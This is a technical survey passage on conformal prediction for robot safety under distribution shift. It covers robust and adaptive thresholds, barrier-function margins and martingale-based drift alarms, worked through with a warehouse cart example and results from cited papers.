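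Both methods assume that the agent's earlier actions don't change the distribution of situations in which it acts. This assumption suits a cart that makes one choice per run, but not one whose current speed depends on its last command. Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on choosing which records to use as training data and on designing sequences similar to biological molecules. In the sequence task, more than 80% of the designs became infeasible without control, and the method lowered this share to the chosen limit. Neither experiment involved a robot controlled through a learned dynamics model.

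### A limit on the size of the shift

Sometimes the engineer can't estimate the new distribution but is willing to assume that it is close to the old one. Closeness here means a small $f$-divergence, a family of measures of the form

$$D_f(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where $P$ is the calibration distribution, $Q$ the deployment distribution, and $f$ a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(z)=\tfrac12|z-1|$ gives the total variation distance, and $f(z)=z\log z$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, build temporal-logic monitors on this assumption, using a result by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues.

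The enlarged threshold follows from asking how much coverage a shift of size $\epsilon$ can remove. Suppose a fixed threshold covers a share $\beta$ of scores under $P$ and $z$ under $Q$. Sorting the scores into hits and misses can't increase the divergence between the two distributions, so

$$\beta f\!\left(\frac{z}{\beta}\right)+(1-\beta) f\!\left(\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\right)\le\epsilon.$$

The smallest $z$ that satisfies this, called $g(\beta)$, is the worst possible coverage after the shift, so the engineer needs a threshold with $g(\beta)\ge 1-\alpha$. For total variation, the left side is $|z-\beta|$, so $g(\beta)=\max(0,\beta-\epsilon)$ and the threshold must cover a fraction $1-\alpha+\epsilon$ of the old scores. With $n$ calibration errors, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\epsilon)\rceil$-th smallest. For 999 errors, a 90% target and $\epsilon=0.05$, that is the 950th smallest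 error instead of the 900th.

Suppose a cart planner drives fast on 15% of its steps instead of 10%, which is a total variation distance of 0.05. The robust threshold is 0.2 m/s, which covers 95% of the calibration errors. It covers 92.5% of errors after the shift, while the old threshold of 0.1 m/s covers 85%. If the engineer had known that the change was in speed, weighting would have given a threshold of 0.167 m/s and exactly 90% coverage. The robust threshold is higher because it must also cover shifts that move the extra 5% of steps to errors of any size.

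For the planner that drives fast 40% of the time, the total variation distance is 0.3, so the total variation method gives an infinite threshold, as it does for any distance above $\alpha$. The same change has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.31. Allowing for every distribution within that divergence of the old one requires a threshold of 0.297 m/s, which covers 99.83% of the old errors. The threshold is finite because Kullback–Leibler divergence heavily penalises a distribution that makes very rare errors common, whereas total variation does not. Estimating this threshold takes at least 570 calibration errors.

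Zhao and colleagues take $\epsilon$ as given, but an engineer rarely knows this distance before deployment. If the engineer assumes 0.05 and the true distance is 0.3, the guarantee falls from 90% to 65%.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the required radius small. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, determines how the other agents behave. A generative model trained on data from different conditions produces synthetic calibration runs for the density the robot currently observes, so the robust threshold only has to cover the difference between the generated runs and reality. In simulated traffic, their planner committed fewer safety violations than one with a fixed calibration set. They still have to assume a value for the generator's error, though it should be smaller than the full difference between light and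 heavy traffic.

### Recalibrating between policy updates

Neither repair handles a controller that widens or narrows its safety margin when the threshold changes. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, study controllers based on a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive or zero exactly where the system is safe. At every moment, the controller picks the action closest to the one it wants, subject to

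$$\langle\nabla h(x),\hat f(x,u)\rangle+\gamma h(x)\;\ge\;\|\nabla h(x)\|\,r.$$

The first term is the rate of change of $h$ predicted by the model $\hat f$, which here predicts the state's rate of change. The condition allows $h$ to fall only slowly when it is close to zero. The margin $r$ allows for model error. If the error never exceeds $r$ during a run, the system stays safe, so a conformal threshold on the largest error per run is a natural choice for $r$.

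Reusing a threshold calibrated under one controller can make another controller unsafe. In one paper's example, the state must stay at or above zero, the model is $\dot x = u$, and the truth is $\dot x=-(1+x)u$, so the model has the control direction backwards. The calibration controller always applies $u=-0.3$, which in reality moves the state away from the boundary, so every run is safe. Over two seconds, the 90% threshold on the model error is about 1.34. To stay safe under the model, a barrier controller with that margin and $\gamma=0.5$ applies a large positive $u$, which in reality drives the state across the boundary on every run. The model error is then at least 2.5 from the start, so coverage is zero.

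Their repair limits how much each change of margin can affect the errors. If the dynamics, the model and the controller all respond smoothly to changes, there is a constant $\kappa$ such that changing the margin from $r$ to $r'$ changes the largest error of a run from the same starting state by at most $\kappa|r'-r|$. After each episode of calibration runs with margin $r_j$ and threshold $q_j$, the next margin only has to satisfy

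$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|.$$

For $\kappa<1$, the smallest solution is $(q_j-\kappa r_j)/(1-\kappa)$ if $q_j\ge r_j$, and $(q_j+\kappa r_j)/(1+\kappa)$ otherwise.

Suppose the cart ran with a margin of 0.15 m/s and the runs gave a threshold of 0.25 m/s. With $\kappa=0.3$, the next margin is $(0.25-0.045)/0.7=0.293$ m/s. The extra 0.043 m/s covers any increase in the errors that the new margin could cause. If the next episode gives a threshold of 0.24 m/s, the margin falls to $(0.24+0.088)/1.3=0.252$ m/s. Each step is safe to deploy with the chosen probability because its margin already includes an allowance for the policy change.

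The rule requires $\kappa$ to be below 1, and the proof that the margins settle requires it to be below 1/3. The planner that sped up whenever its margin shrank violates both conditions. Its 90% threshold fell from 0.25 to 0.095 m/s when its margin rose from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s, so $\kappa$ is at least 0.155/0.15, or about 1.03. With $\kappa$ that large, no margin satisfies the inequality when the threshold is above the current margin. The theoretical value of $\kappa$ also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so engineers may have to estimate it from data.

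Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the rule, with $\kappa = 0.3$ and 200 calibration runs per episode, on a simulated robot that moves through a maze of 17 round obstacles. An unmodelled effect turns the robot's velocity near each obstacle. The margin fell from 2.75 to about 2.38 within roughly two episodes. The largest error stayed within the margin on 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. It did so on 87.2% of runs when the margin was the latest threshold, and on 66.8% when it was the threshold from the first episode. The rule probably exceeded the target partly because the correction for a single calibration set selects the 198th smallest of the 200 errors.

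None of the three methods caused a collision in the maze, so the experiment confirms the bound on model error but doesn't show a gain in safety. A pendulum test showed more clearly that a margin helps, because a controller without one failed to stabilise the pendulum, though calibrating once was enough in that test.

### A change in the floor

All the likelihood ratios above assume that a given state and action still lead to the same distribution of next states. The wet floor from the earlier example breaks this assumption. If the slow errors it pushes above 0.1 m/s are spread evenly up to 0.3 m/s, the errors have the same distribution as under the faster planner, even though the cart still has its old controller. The weights depend only on states and actions, which have not changed, so every weight is 1 and the threshold stays at 0.1 m/s.

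| Repair | Threshold, faster planner (m/s) | Coverage | Threshold, wet floor (m/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 60% | 0.10 | 60% |
| Weighting | 0.25 | 90% | 0.10 | 60% |
| Total variation limit of 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.31 | 0.297 | 99% | 0.297 | 99% |
| Calibration on new runs | 0.25 | 90% | 0.25 | 90% |

A planner on the wet floor needs a wider margin, which only the methods in the last two rows provide. For a monitor, weighting is better because it doesn't correct for the floor. With the weighted threshold, the miss rate is 10% for the faster planner but still 40% on the wet floor, so the engineer can tell the two apart. Calibrating on new runs would absorb the wet floor into the threshold, and a robust threshold wide enough for the shift would hide it. Recalibrating between episodes also hides the shift after one episode.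 If the floor gets wet between two episodes, the margin is too small for the next one, but the margin for the episode after that is already calibrated to the wet floor.

A fault is harder to separate from a policy change when it also changes where the cart goes. If the wet floor makes the cart slide and spend 40% of its steps at high speed, a classifier trained on states and actions will raise the threshold to 0.25 m/s, as it would for a new planner. The higher threshold hides the slow errors between 0.1 and 0.25 m/s. The engineer can avoid this by letting the weights change only when someone changes the controller.

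As with the pedestrian forecasts, a missing input can make the kernel appear to change. If a new schedule gives the cart heavier loads and the load is not part of its recorded state, the ratio can't account for the difference. A load sensor would let weighting correct this shift, provided the cart sometimes carried heavy loads during calibration.

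## Adaptive conformal inference on a running system

Weighting, shift limits and recalibration between episodes all leave the threshold fixed while the cart runs. But the cart measures its velocity after every step, so it learns at once whether the last prediction was a hit or a miss. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to change the threshold after every prediction. Their method keeps the target miss rate $\alpha$ and adds a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which sets the threshold at step $t$. After each step,

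$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which raises the threshold, and a hit does the opposite. With $\alpha=0.1$, one miss moves $\alpha_t$ as far as nine hits.

This example keeps the cart's 19 calibration errors, 0.01 to 0.19 m/s, fixed. The threshold is the error with rank $\lceil 20(1-\alpha_t)\rceil$. With $\alpha_1=0.1$, this is the 18th error, 0.18 m/s. If $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.055, which raises the rank to 19 and the threshold to 0.19 m/s. A second miss lowers $\alpha_t$ to 0.01 and raises the rank to 20, so the threshold is infinite because there are only 19 errors. Each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005, so eight hits bring it back to 0.05 and the threshold to 0.19 m/s. Ten more return the threshold to 0.18 m/s.

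### Why the average miss rate converges

The proof has two steps. The first is to show that $\alpha_t$ always lies between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the region contains every outcome, so the next step is a hit and $\alpha_t$ rises. It can therefore only drop below 0 from a value of at least 0, and a single update moves it by less than $\gamma$, so it stays above $-\gamma$. When $\alpha_t$ is above 1, the region is empty and every step is a miss, so the same argument keeps it below $1+\gamma$.

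The second step adds up the updates. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\text{err}_t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The numerator is at most $\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma$ in absolute value, so the difference shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. For the cart the bound is $19/T$, so the average miss rate is within one percentage point of 10% after 1,900 steps, or about three minutes at ten steps a second. With $\gamma=0.005$, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the same guarantee takes half an hour.

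The proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) restates the proof and notes that it requires neither exchangeability nor stationarity. The guarantee therefore holds in closed loop, even for the planner that speeds up when its margin shrinks. The engineer can also change the model or the stored errors while the system runs. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises its residuals as data arrive and keeps the guarantee, because the update depends only on the sequence of hits and misses.

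### An average over time

The guarantee covers the share of misses over a long run, not the probability of a miss at any given step. Suppose a fault adds 0.2 m/s to every error, so that every error exceeds 0.19 m/s. After two misses and eight hits, a third miss lowers $\alpha_t$ to 0.005. Nine hits with an infinite region bring it back to 0.05, and the next step is another miss. This cycle repeats for as long as the fault lasts, so the miss rate is exactly 10% even though every finite region misses.

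*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method whose coverage also holds among the steps that share a threshold. The cart's cycle lacks this property, since coverage is 0% when the threshold is 0.19 m/s and 100% when it is infinite. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) acknowledge that their original rule may reach its target by alternating between regions that are too small and too large. To address this, they tune the step size $\gamma$ by running several copies of the rule in parallel with different values of $\gamma$ and picking among them at random, favouring those with the smallest recent loss. A copy's loss grows linearly with the distance between its $\alpha_t$ and the largest value that would still have given a hit. At a 10% target, the loss per unit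 of distance is nine times higher when $\alpha_t$ was too large than when it was too small.

The method suits forecasting better than control. Gibbs and Candès adapted it from an algorithm for systems in which actions affect future states, and dropped the part that accounts for that effect because their forecasts don't influence what they predict. On the cart, the method would evaluate every copy using errors that occurred under the thresholds actually used. A copy with a larger margin might have slowed the cart and led to different errors.

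Their original experiment also predicted something the forecaster doesn't influence, the daily volatility of share prices. With a 90% target, coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the variation expected by chance for all 12 stocks they examined. A version with fixed $\alpha_t$ clearly failed to do this on the four stocks they displayed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

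### When the region is infinite

When the region is infinite, the planner has to treat any velocity as possible at the next step. No action then keeps the whole region clear of the loading dock, so the planner needs a fallback, such as braking. Braking doesn't show whether the model is right, because every step counts as a hit while the region is infinite. After eight steps, or 0.8 seconds, the cart's threshold is back to 0.19 m/s even if the fault remains.

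The region can also become infinite when nothing is wrong. Suppose the cart's errors are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 m/s, so that its 19 calibration errors are typical. With $\gamma=0.05$, the region is infinite on about 5% of steps. A smaller $\gamma$ makes this rarer but slows the response. With $\gamma=0.005$, it takes 12 misses in a row, instead of two, to reach an infinite region.

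An engineer might prefer to cap the threshold, which is harmless if the cap is a true physical limit. If no force on the cart can make its velocity differ from the prediction by more than 1 m/s in one step, a threshold of 1 m/s covers every possible outcome. A cap below the largest possible error invalidates the first step of the proof, because a miss can then occur even when $\alpha_t$ is below 0.

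Clipping $\alpha_t$ itself to the range from 0 to 1 breaks the second step. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) works out the cost. If $L_t$ is the amount by which the update would have taken $\alpha_t$ below 0, and $U_t$ the amount above 1, the average miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by an additional

$$\frac{1}{\gamma T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(L_t-U_t).$$

Suppose the cart's threshold can't exceed 0.19 m/s and the fault adds 0.2 m/s to every error. Three misses bring $\alpha_t$ to 0, and after that every miss adds 0.045 to the sum of the $L_t$. The extra term approaches $0.045/0.05=0.9$, so the miss rate approaches 100%.

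*SPLICE* (2026), a paper on filling gaps in time series, clips $\alpha_t$ but claims that the miss rate still converges to $\alpha$ for any data. Its proof adds up the updates as if there were no clipping, and the faulty cart is a counterexample to the claim. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the rule to a world model's latent prediction errors and states the guarantee only for unclipped $\alpha_t$.

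Another option is to adjust the threshold directly, with $q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(\text{err}_t-\alpha)$. The threshold then stays finite, and the average miss rate still converges if the scores have an upper limit, but the response is slower. With $\eta=0.02$ m/s, a miss raises the threshold by 0.018 m/s. If every error suddenly became 0.5 m/s, a threshold of 0.18 m/s would take 18 misses in a row to reach that level.

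### Forecasts several steps ahead

A ten-step forecast gives no hit or miss with which to update the threshold until ten steps later. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the most recent forecast that they can check. At each time $t$, and for each number of steps ahead $\tau$ up to the planning horizon, their algorithm does the following:

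1. It compares the agent's current position with the forecast made $\tau$ steps ago. The distance is the time-lagged score.
2. It updates a separate working miss rate for $\tau$, according to whether that score exceeded the current threshold.
3. It computes a new threshold for $\tau$ from past lagged scores.
4. It plans a path that keeps each forecast position at least the safety distance plus the threshold away, and executes the first action.

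Their theorem covers only one-step forecasts. For longer ones, the rule calibrates the threshold against the next lagged score, which comes from a forecast made $\tau-1$ steps ago, but the planner applies that threshold to the forecast it is making now. If errors are growing, the threshold is too small for the new forecast.

Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each target miss rate. The drone planned ten steps ahead, 20 times a second. At a 2.5% target miss rate, the adaptive planner passed the frisbee at little more than half the average distance of a planner that treated the errors as Gaussian. The adaptive planner found a plan in 83.8% of runs and avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those, compared with 97.1% and 100% for the Gaussian planner. Dixit and colleagues attribute the missing plans to sudden changes in the size of the regions when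 the adaptive method's step size is too large.

This exposes a conflict between the two guarantees. The coverage proof relies on the region becoming large enough, after a run of misses, to rule out another miss, while the safety theorem assumes that the planner finds a plan at every step. Both hold only if a plan exists even at the largest margin.

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* extends the coverage guarantee to the whole horizon. For a horizon of $P$ steps, it keeps $P$ thresholds and uses them in turn. The threshold chosen at each step applies to the next $P$ steps and stays fixed until they are over. The score for those steps is then available, and the direct rule raises or lowers the threshold before its next use. Each threshold therefore has an ordinary sequence of hits and misses, so its average miss rate converges, and so does the average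 over all the thresholds.

The method bounds the error in the model's predicted rate of change. Sensors can't measure this error directly, so the score compares the measured and predicted changes in state over every interval within the last horizon and takes the largest gap. Suppose the cart's measured change in velocity since the start of a window exceeds the predicted change by 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.02 and $-0.01$ m/s at five successive moments. The final gap is 0.01 m/s in size, but the score is 0.06 m/s, the difference between the third and fifth values, so errors that later cancel still count.

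A short burst of large error can still produce only a small accumulated gap. To bound the size of such a burst, the method assumes that the error changes at a rate of at most $L_d$. An error of size $D$ then takes at least $D/L_d$ to build up or die away, and contributes at least $D^2/(2L_d)$ to the gap. If the gap is within the threshold $q$ and the horizon is long enough, the error is at most $\sqrt{2L_dq}$. For $q=0.05$ m/s, $L_d=1$ m/s³ and a half-second horizon, the bound is 0.32 m/s², although a constant error would need only 0.1 m/s² to produce that gap. A cart that rolls onto a wet patch violates the assumption, because its braking changes almost instantly.

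The paper tests the method on a simulated quadcopter that has five seconds to fly 9 m through wind and past three obstacles. A neural network models the aerodynamic forces and adjusts its weights in flight. With a coverage target of 90%, the bound contained the true error 98.77% of the time, and the quadcopter passed through a narrow gap. With a planner that took its bound from a disturbance observer, a standard way to estimate unknown forces, coverage was 50% and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. The test provides little evidence about the long-run guarantee because, at 20 steps a second with a ten-step horizon, each of the ten thresholds receives only about nine updates.

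### Counting severe misses more heavily

The basic rule treats all misses alike. A cart that stops 0.01 m/s outside its region and one that hits the dock both lower $\alpha_t$ by 0.045. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace $\text{err}_t$ with

$$\text{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of any safety violation at that step, scaled between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much cost matters. A harmless miss has the same effect as before. With $\beta=10$, a miss that ends in a violation of cost 0.2 counts as three misses. On the cart, it would lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to $-0.045$, and the region would stay infinite until 19 hits had followed. In place of infinity, Wu and colleagues use a finite upper limit on the error, and assume that the controller always has an action that is safe even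 with that margin, such as emergency braking.

The telescoping proof shows that the average weighted miss converges to $\alpha$. The planner requires its predicted safety value, which is negative outside the safe set, to be at least the threshold, so a violation can happen only on a miss. The long-run violation rate is therefore at most $\alpha$. Each violation of cost $c_t$ adds at least $\beta c_t$ to the weighted misses, so the long-run average cost is at most $\alpha/\beta$.

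Wu and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated control problems whose dynamics changed over time, with a task that rewarded leaving the safe set. At the same $\alpha$, it had fewer and cheaper violations than the standard rule on all four. But the same $\alpha$ is not a fair comparison, because weighting the misses also makes the target stricter. With $\beta=100$ on MountainCar, in which a car drives on a hilly track, the average violation counted as about six misses. The results for this problem, from 10,000 steps each, include the standard rule at a lower target:

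| Rule | $\alpha$ | Steps with a violation | Average violation cost | Task cost (×10⁻³, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |

The standard rule at 1% did better than the cost-aware rule at 10% on all three measures. It can also match the guarantee on cost. No violation costs more than 1, so the standard rule with $\alpha=0.001$ limits the average cost to 0.001, as does the cost-aware rule with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=100$. Unlike the standard rule, the cost-aware rule allows harmless misses to remain frequent, which should help most when few misses lead to a violation.

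### Hidden faults and visible margins

A rule that always restores the target miss rate also removes the evidence a monitor would use. On the cart, $\alpha_t$ never falls below 0.005, so there are at most $0.1T+1.9$ misses in the first $T$ steps, whatever goes wrong. A monitor that counts misses of the adaptive region would register at most two more than usual.

Evidence of a model mismatch then shows up in $\alpha_t$ and the threshold, both of which can be recorded. The table compares the adaptive rule with a fixed threshold of 0.18 m/s, for a cart whose errors in normal operation are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 m/s.

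| Change in the errors | Misses, fixed threshold | Misses, adaptive rule | Steps with an infinite region | Usual range of $\alpha_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| 0.04 m/s larger | 30% | 10% | 60% | below 0.1 |
| 0.2 m/s larger | 100% | 10% | 90% | at most 0.05 |
| Halved | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.5 to 0.65 |

The last row shows the heavier load that made the cart's velocity easier to predict. With that load, $\alpha_t$ climbs to 0.55 within nine seconds.

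Whether a fault shows up in $\alpha_t$ or in the threshold depends on which scores are stored. With fixed calibration errors, $\alpha_t$ stays displaced for as long as the fault lasts. Gibbs and Candès advise against fixed scores because coverage can drift far from the target when old errors no longer match current conditions, and most implementations use a window of recent errors. If the cart used the last 30 errors, the faulty ones would fill the window in three seconds. The threshold would then settle near 0.38 m/s, about twice its normal value, but $\alpha_t$ would drift back towards its usual range, so an engineer who watched only $\alpha_t$ would conclude that the fault had gone.

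When the experimenters froze the weights of the quadcopter's neural network, the bound still covered the true error 94.0% of the time, so coverage again gave no sign that the model was worse. The sign was the safety margin, which grew until the quadcopter could no longer fit through the gap. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that forecast intervals for a software agent's score widened by 35% within six hours of a new release, then narrowed again over 48 hours.

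Neither signal identifies the cause of a change. The threshold also rises when the planner starts to drive faster, even if the floor and the wheels are the same. Neither signal comes with a false-alarm rate. The cart's $\alpha_t$ varies between 0.05 and 0.2 in normal operation, so a low value on one step is weak evidence of a change.

A monitor can avoid the problem by keeping a fixed threshold alongside the adaptive one. The planner uses the adaptive threshold for its margin, and the monitor counts misses of the fixed one. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) detects drift this way, using a fixed threshold's coverage over blocks of time. It compares many blocks because a shift that raises errors in one period and lowers them in the next can cancel out in a count from a single starting point. Turning these counts into an alarm with a known error rate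 requires a formal test.

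## Turning prediction misses into an alarm

At a 10% miss rate, even a perfect model misses about 20 times in 200 steps, so a single miss can't serve as an alarm. A count of misses is also unreliable by itself, because the cart's threshold comes from only 19 errors and its true miss rate varies between calibration sets. With an exact threshold and independent errors, the count would have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4. The varying miss rate raises the standard deviation to nearly 14, so a count of 35 would not be unusual.

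Checking repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a standard lower bound for an average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it was wrong at least once quickly exceeded 10%. A monitor that checks the cart after every step therefore needs a false-alarm rate that holds over the whole monitoring period.

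### One test per run

The simplest approach calibrates a threshold on the largest one-step error of each normal run and raises an alarm at the first step whose error exceeds it. As long as the controller and the environment stay the same, a normal run raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$.

The largest error reveals sudden jolts but can miss a small, persistent fault. Suppose the cart's velocity errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. Over 200 steps, the 5% threshold is about 0.073 m/s. A dragging brake that shifts every error by 0.02 m/s triggers an alarm in only about 55% of runs. The average signed error over the run would easily reveal this fault, because the brake shifts that average by 14 times its standard deviation, but it is available only when the run ends.

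### Accumulating evidence step by step

A monitor can also test each step separately, using the conformal p-value $(k+1)/(n+1)$, where $k$ of the $n$ calibration errors are at least as large as the new one. An engineer could divide a 5% false-alarm rate equally among 200 steps and raise an alarm when any p-value is at most 0.00025. This would require at least 3,999 calibration errors, and a long series of moderately large errors would still not trigger an alarm.

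Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, combine the evidence from all steps. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that conditions have changed. Before each step, the gambler chooses a non-negative function $g$ of the p-value whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1. After the step, the wealth is multiplied by $g(p)$. If conditions haven't changed and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is

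$$\int_0^1 g(p)\,dp = 1.$$

The gambler's expected wealth after the next step then equals the current wealth, whatever happened before. A process with this property is a martingale.

The power martingale uses the bet $g(p)=\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. This is a valid bet because $\int_0^1 \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}\,dp = 1$. Small p-values increase the martingale. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the multiplier is $0.5/\sqrt p$, which is above 1 when $p$ is below 0.25 and falls to 0.5 when $p=1$.

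Ville's inequality turns the wealth $M_t$ into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate:

$$P(M_t \ge C \text{ at any time } t)\le \frac1C.$$

To prove it, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches $C$. The expected wealth at any time is still 1. Since wealth is never negative, its expected value is at least $C$ times the probability that the gambler has reached $C$ by then. That probability is therefore at most $1/C$, however long the monitoring continues. An alarm that sounds when the wealth reaches 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

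Suppose the floor loses friction and every new error exceeds all 19 of the cart's calibration errors. Each p-value is then 0.05, and each step multiplies the wealth by 2.24. The wealth is 2.24, 5, 11.2 and 25 after the first four steps, so the monitor raises an alarm on the fourth, after 0.4 seconds.

No other $\varepsilon$ would reach 20 in three steps. An engineer who doesn't want to choose $\varepsilon$ can average the final wealth over all values between 0 and 1, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. The average is about 15 after four steps and 34 after five, so averaging delays this alarm by one step.

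The power bet won't detect the heavier load that halves the cart's errors, because its wealth shrinks when p-values are large. The bet $g(p)=1+(p-0.5)$ gains wealth in that case, but it needs exactly uniform p-values, and the formula $(k+1)/(n+1)$ gives values that are slightly too large on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore state the test for bets that never increase with $p$. Replacing $(k+1)$ with $(k+u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, makes the p-values exactly uniform. With this change, the wealth reaches 20 in about 14 steps under the heavier load.

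### Faults after long normal operation

The gambler usually loses wealth while nothing is wrong. With typical p-values and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the cart's wealth shrinks by about 22% per step. After 200 normal steps it is about $10^{-22}$, and the alarm would then come 67 steps after the cart loses friction instead of four.

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by tracking the logarithm of the wealth and resetting it to zero whenever it goes negative. They note that the reset loses the theoretical guarantee, because it gives the gambler new money after each loss.

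Other restarting methods guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms instead. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one of these, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. It adds up the wealth of gamblers, one starting at each step, and raises an alarm when the total reaches $c$. In normal operation, the expected time to the first alarm is at least $c$ steps. The paper's experiments use $c=20{,}000$, which is 33 minutes for the cart. With that threshold, lost friction would trigger an alarm after about a dozen steps. A false alarm every half hour would be tolerable if it only slowed the cart, but not if it stopped the warehouse.

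### Growing and fixed reference sets

Ville's inequality applied above because we assumed the p-values were independent. The original conformal martingales ensure independence by ranking each new error among all the errors so far, including those recorded during operation. If the data are exchangeable, the rank of the newest error is independent of the order of the earlier ones.

However, once a fault begins, the errors it causes enter the reference set and make later ones look less unusual. Suppose the wet floor dries, so each error is slightly smaller than the previous one but still larger than all 19 original errors. The p-values are then 1/20, 2/21, 3/22 and so on. With the same bet, the wealth peaks at 6.6 on the sixth step and then falls, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

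Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same problem in simulations of a classifier whose mix of classes changes. When the data came from the changed mix from the start, the martingales didn't grow because there was no earlier data for comparison. When 100 normal examples came first, the martingales still missed the change in many of the 50 runs, even though it reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

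A fixed reference set avoids this contamination, but makes the p-values dependent. If the first new error exceeds all 19 calibration errors, the calibration errors may have been unusually small, so the next one is more likely to exceed them too. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, give the exact probabilities. The $n$ calibration errors divide the number line into $n+1$ intervals. If $N_j$ of the previous new errors fell in interval $j$, the new error at step $t$ falls there with probability

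$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

For the cart, the probabilities that four successive errors each exceed all 19 calibration errors, given that the earlier ones did, are 1/20, 2/21, 3/22 and 4/23. Their product is 1/8,855, about 18 times the 1/160,000 that independence would give. After three such errors, the expected multiplier for the next step is 1.03, so the wealth is no longer a martingale and the fourth-step alarm needs a justification other than Ville's inequality.

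A gambler who adjusts the bets from experience makes the problem worse. Even when nothing has changed, the fraction of new errors above the median calibration error is rarely exactly half, so the gambler can learn which side is more common and increase their wealth by betting on it.

### Conditional martingales

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, keep the reference set fixed and charge the gambler for the uncertainty in it. If $u$ is the share of reference errors no larger than the new one, the multiplier is

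$$1+\kappa\big[\eta(u-\tfrac12)-|\eta|\,b\big].$$

The bet $\eta$ is positive when the gambler expects larger errors and negative when the gambler expects smaller ones. The charge depends on the band $b=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every share computed from the reference set is within $b$ of its true value. The factor $\kappa=1/(\tfrac12+b)$ keeps the wealth from becoming negative. When every share is within the band, the charge cancels any advantage from an unusual reference set, so the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. Including the chance that some share falls outside the band, the overall rate is at most $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\delta$, or 9.75% if both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 5%.

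The correction for a finite reference set slows detection when the set is small. With the cart's 19 errors and $\delta=0.05$, the band is 0.31, and an error above all 19 multiplies the wealth by at most 1.23. An alarm then takes at least 15 steps, even with the largest possible bet from the start. With 999 reference errors, the minimum is five steps.

Shaer and colleagues' gambler also reacts slowly to late faults. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) report in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that the median detection delay was about nine times longer when a change came after 4,000 normal observations. They divide the initial wealth among gamblers who start betting at different times and hold cash until then. A gambler who starts just after the fault has lost nothing, but has only a small share of the money.

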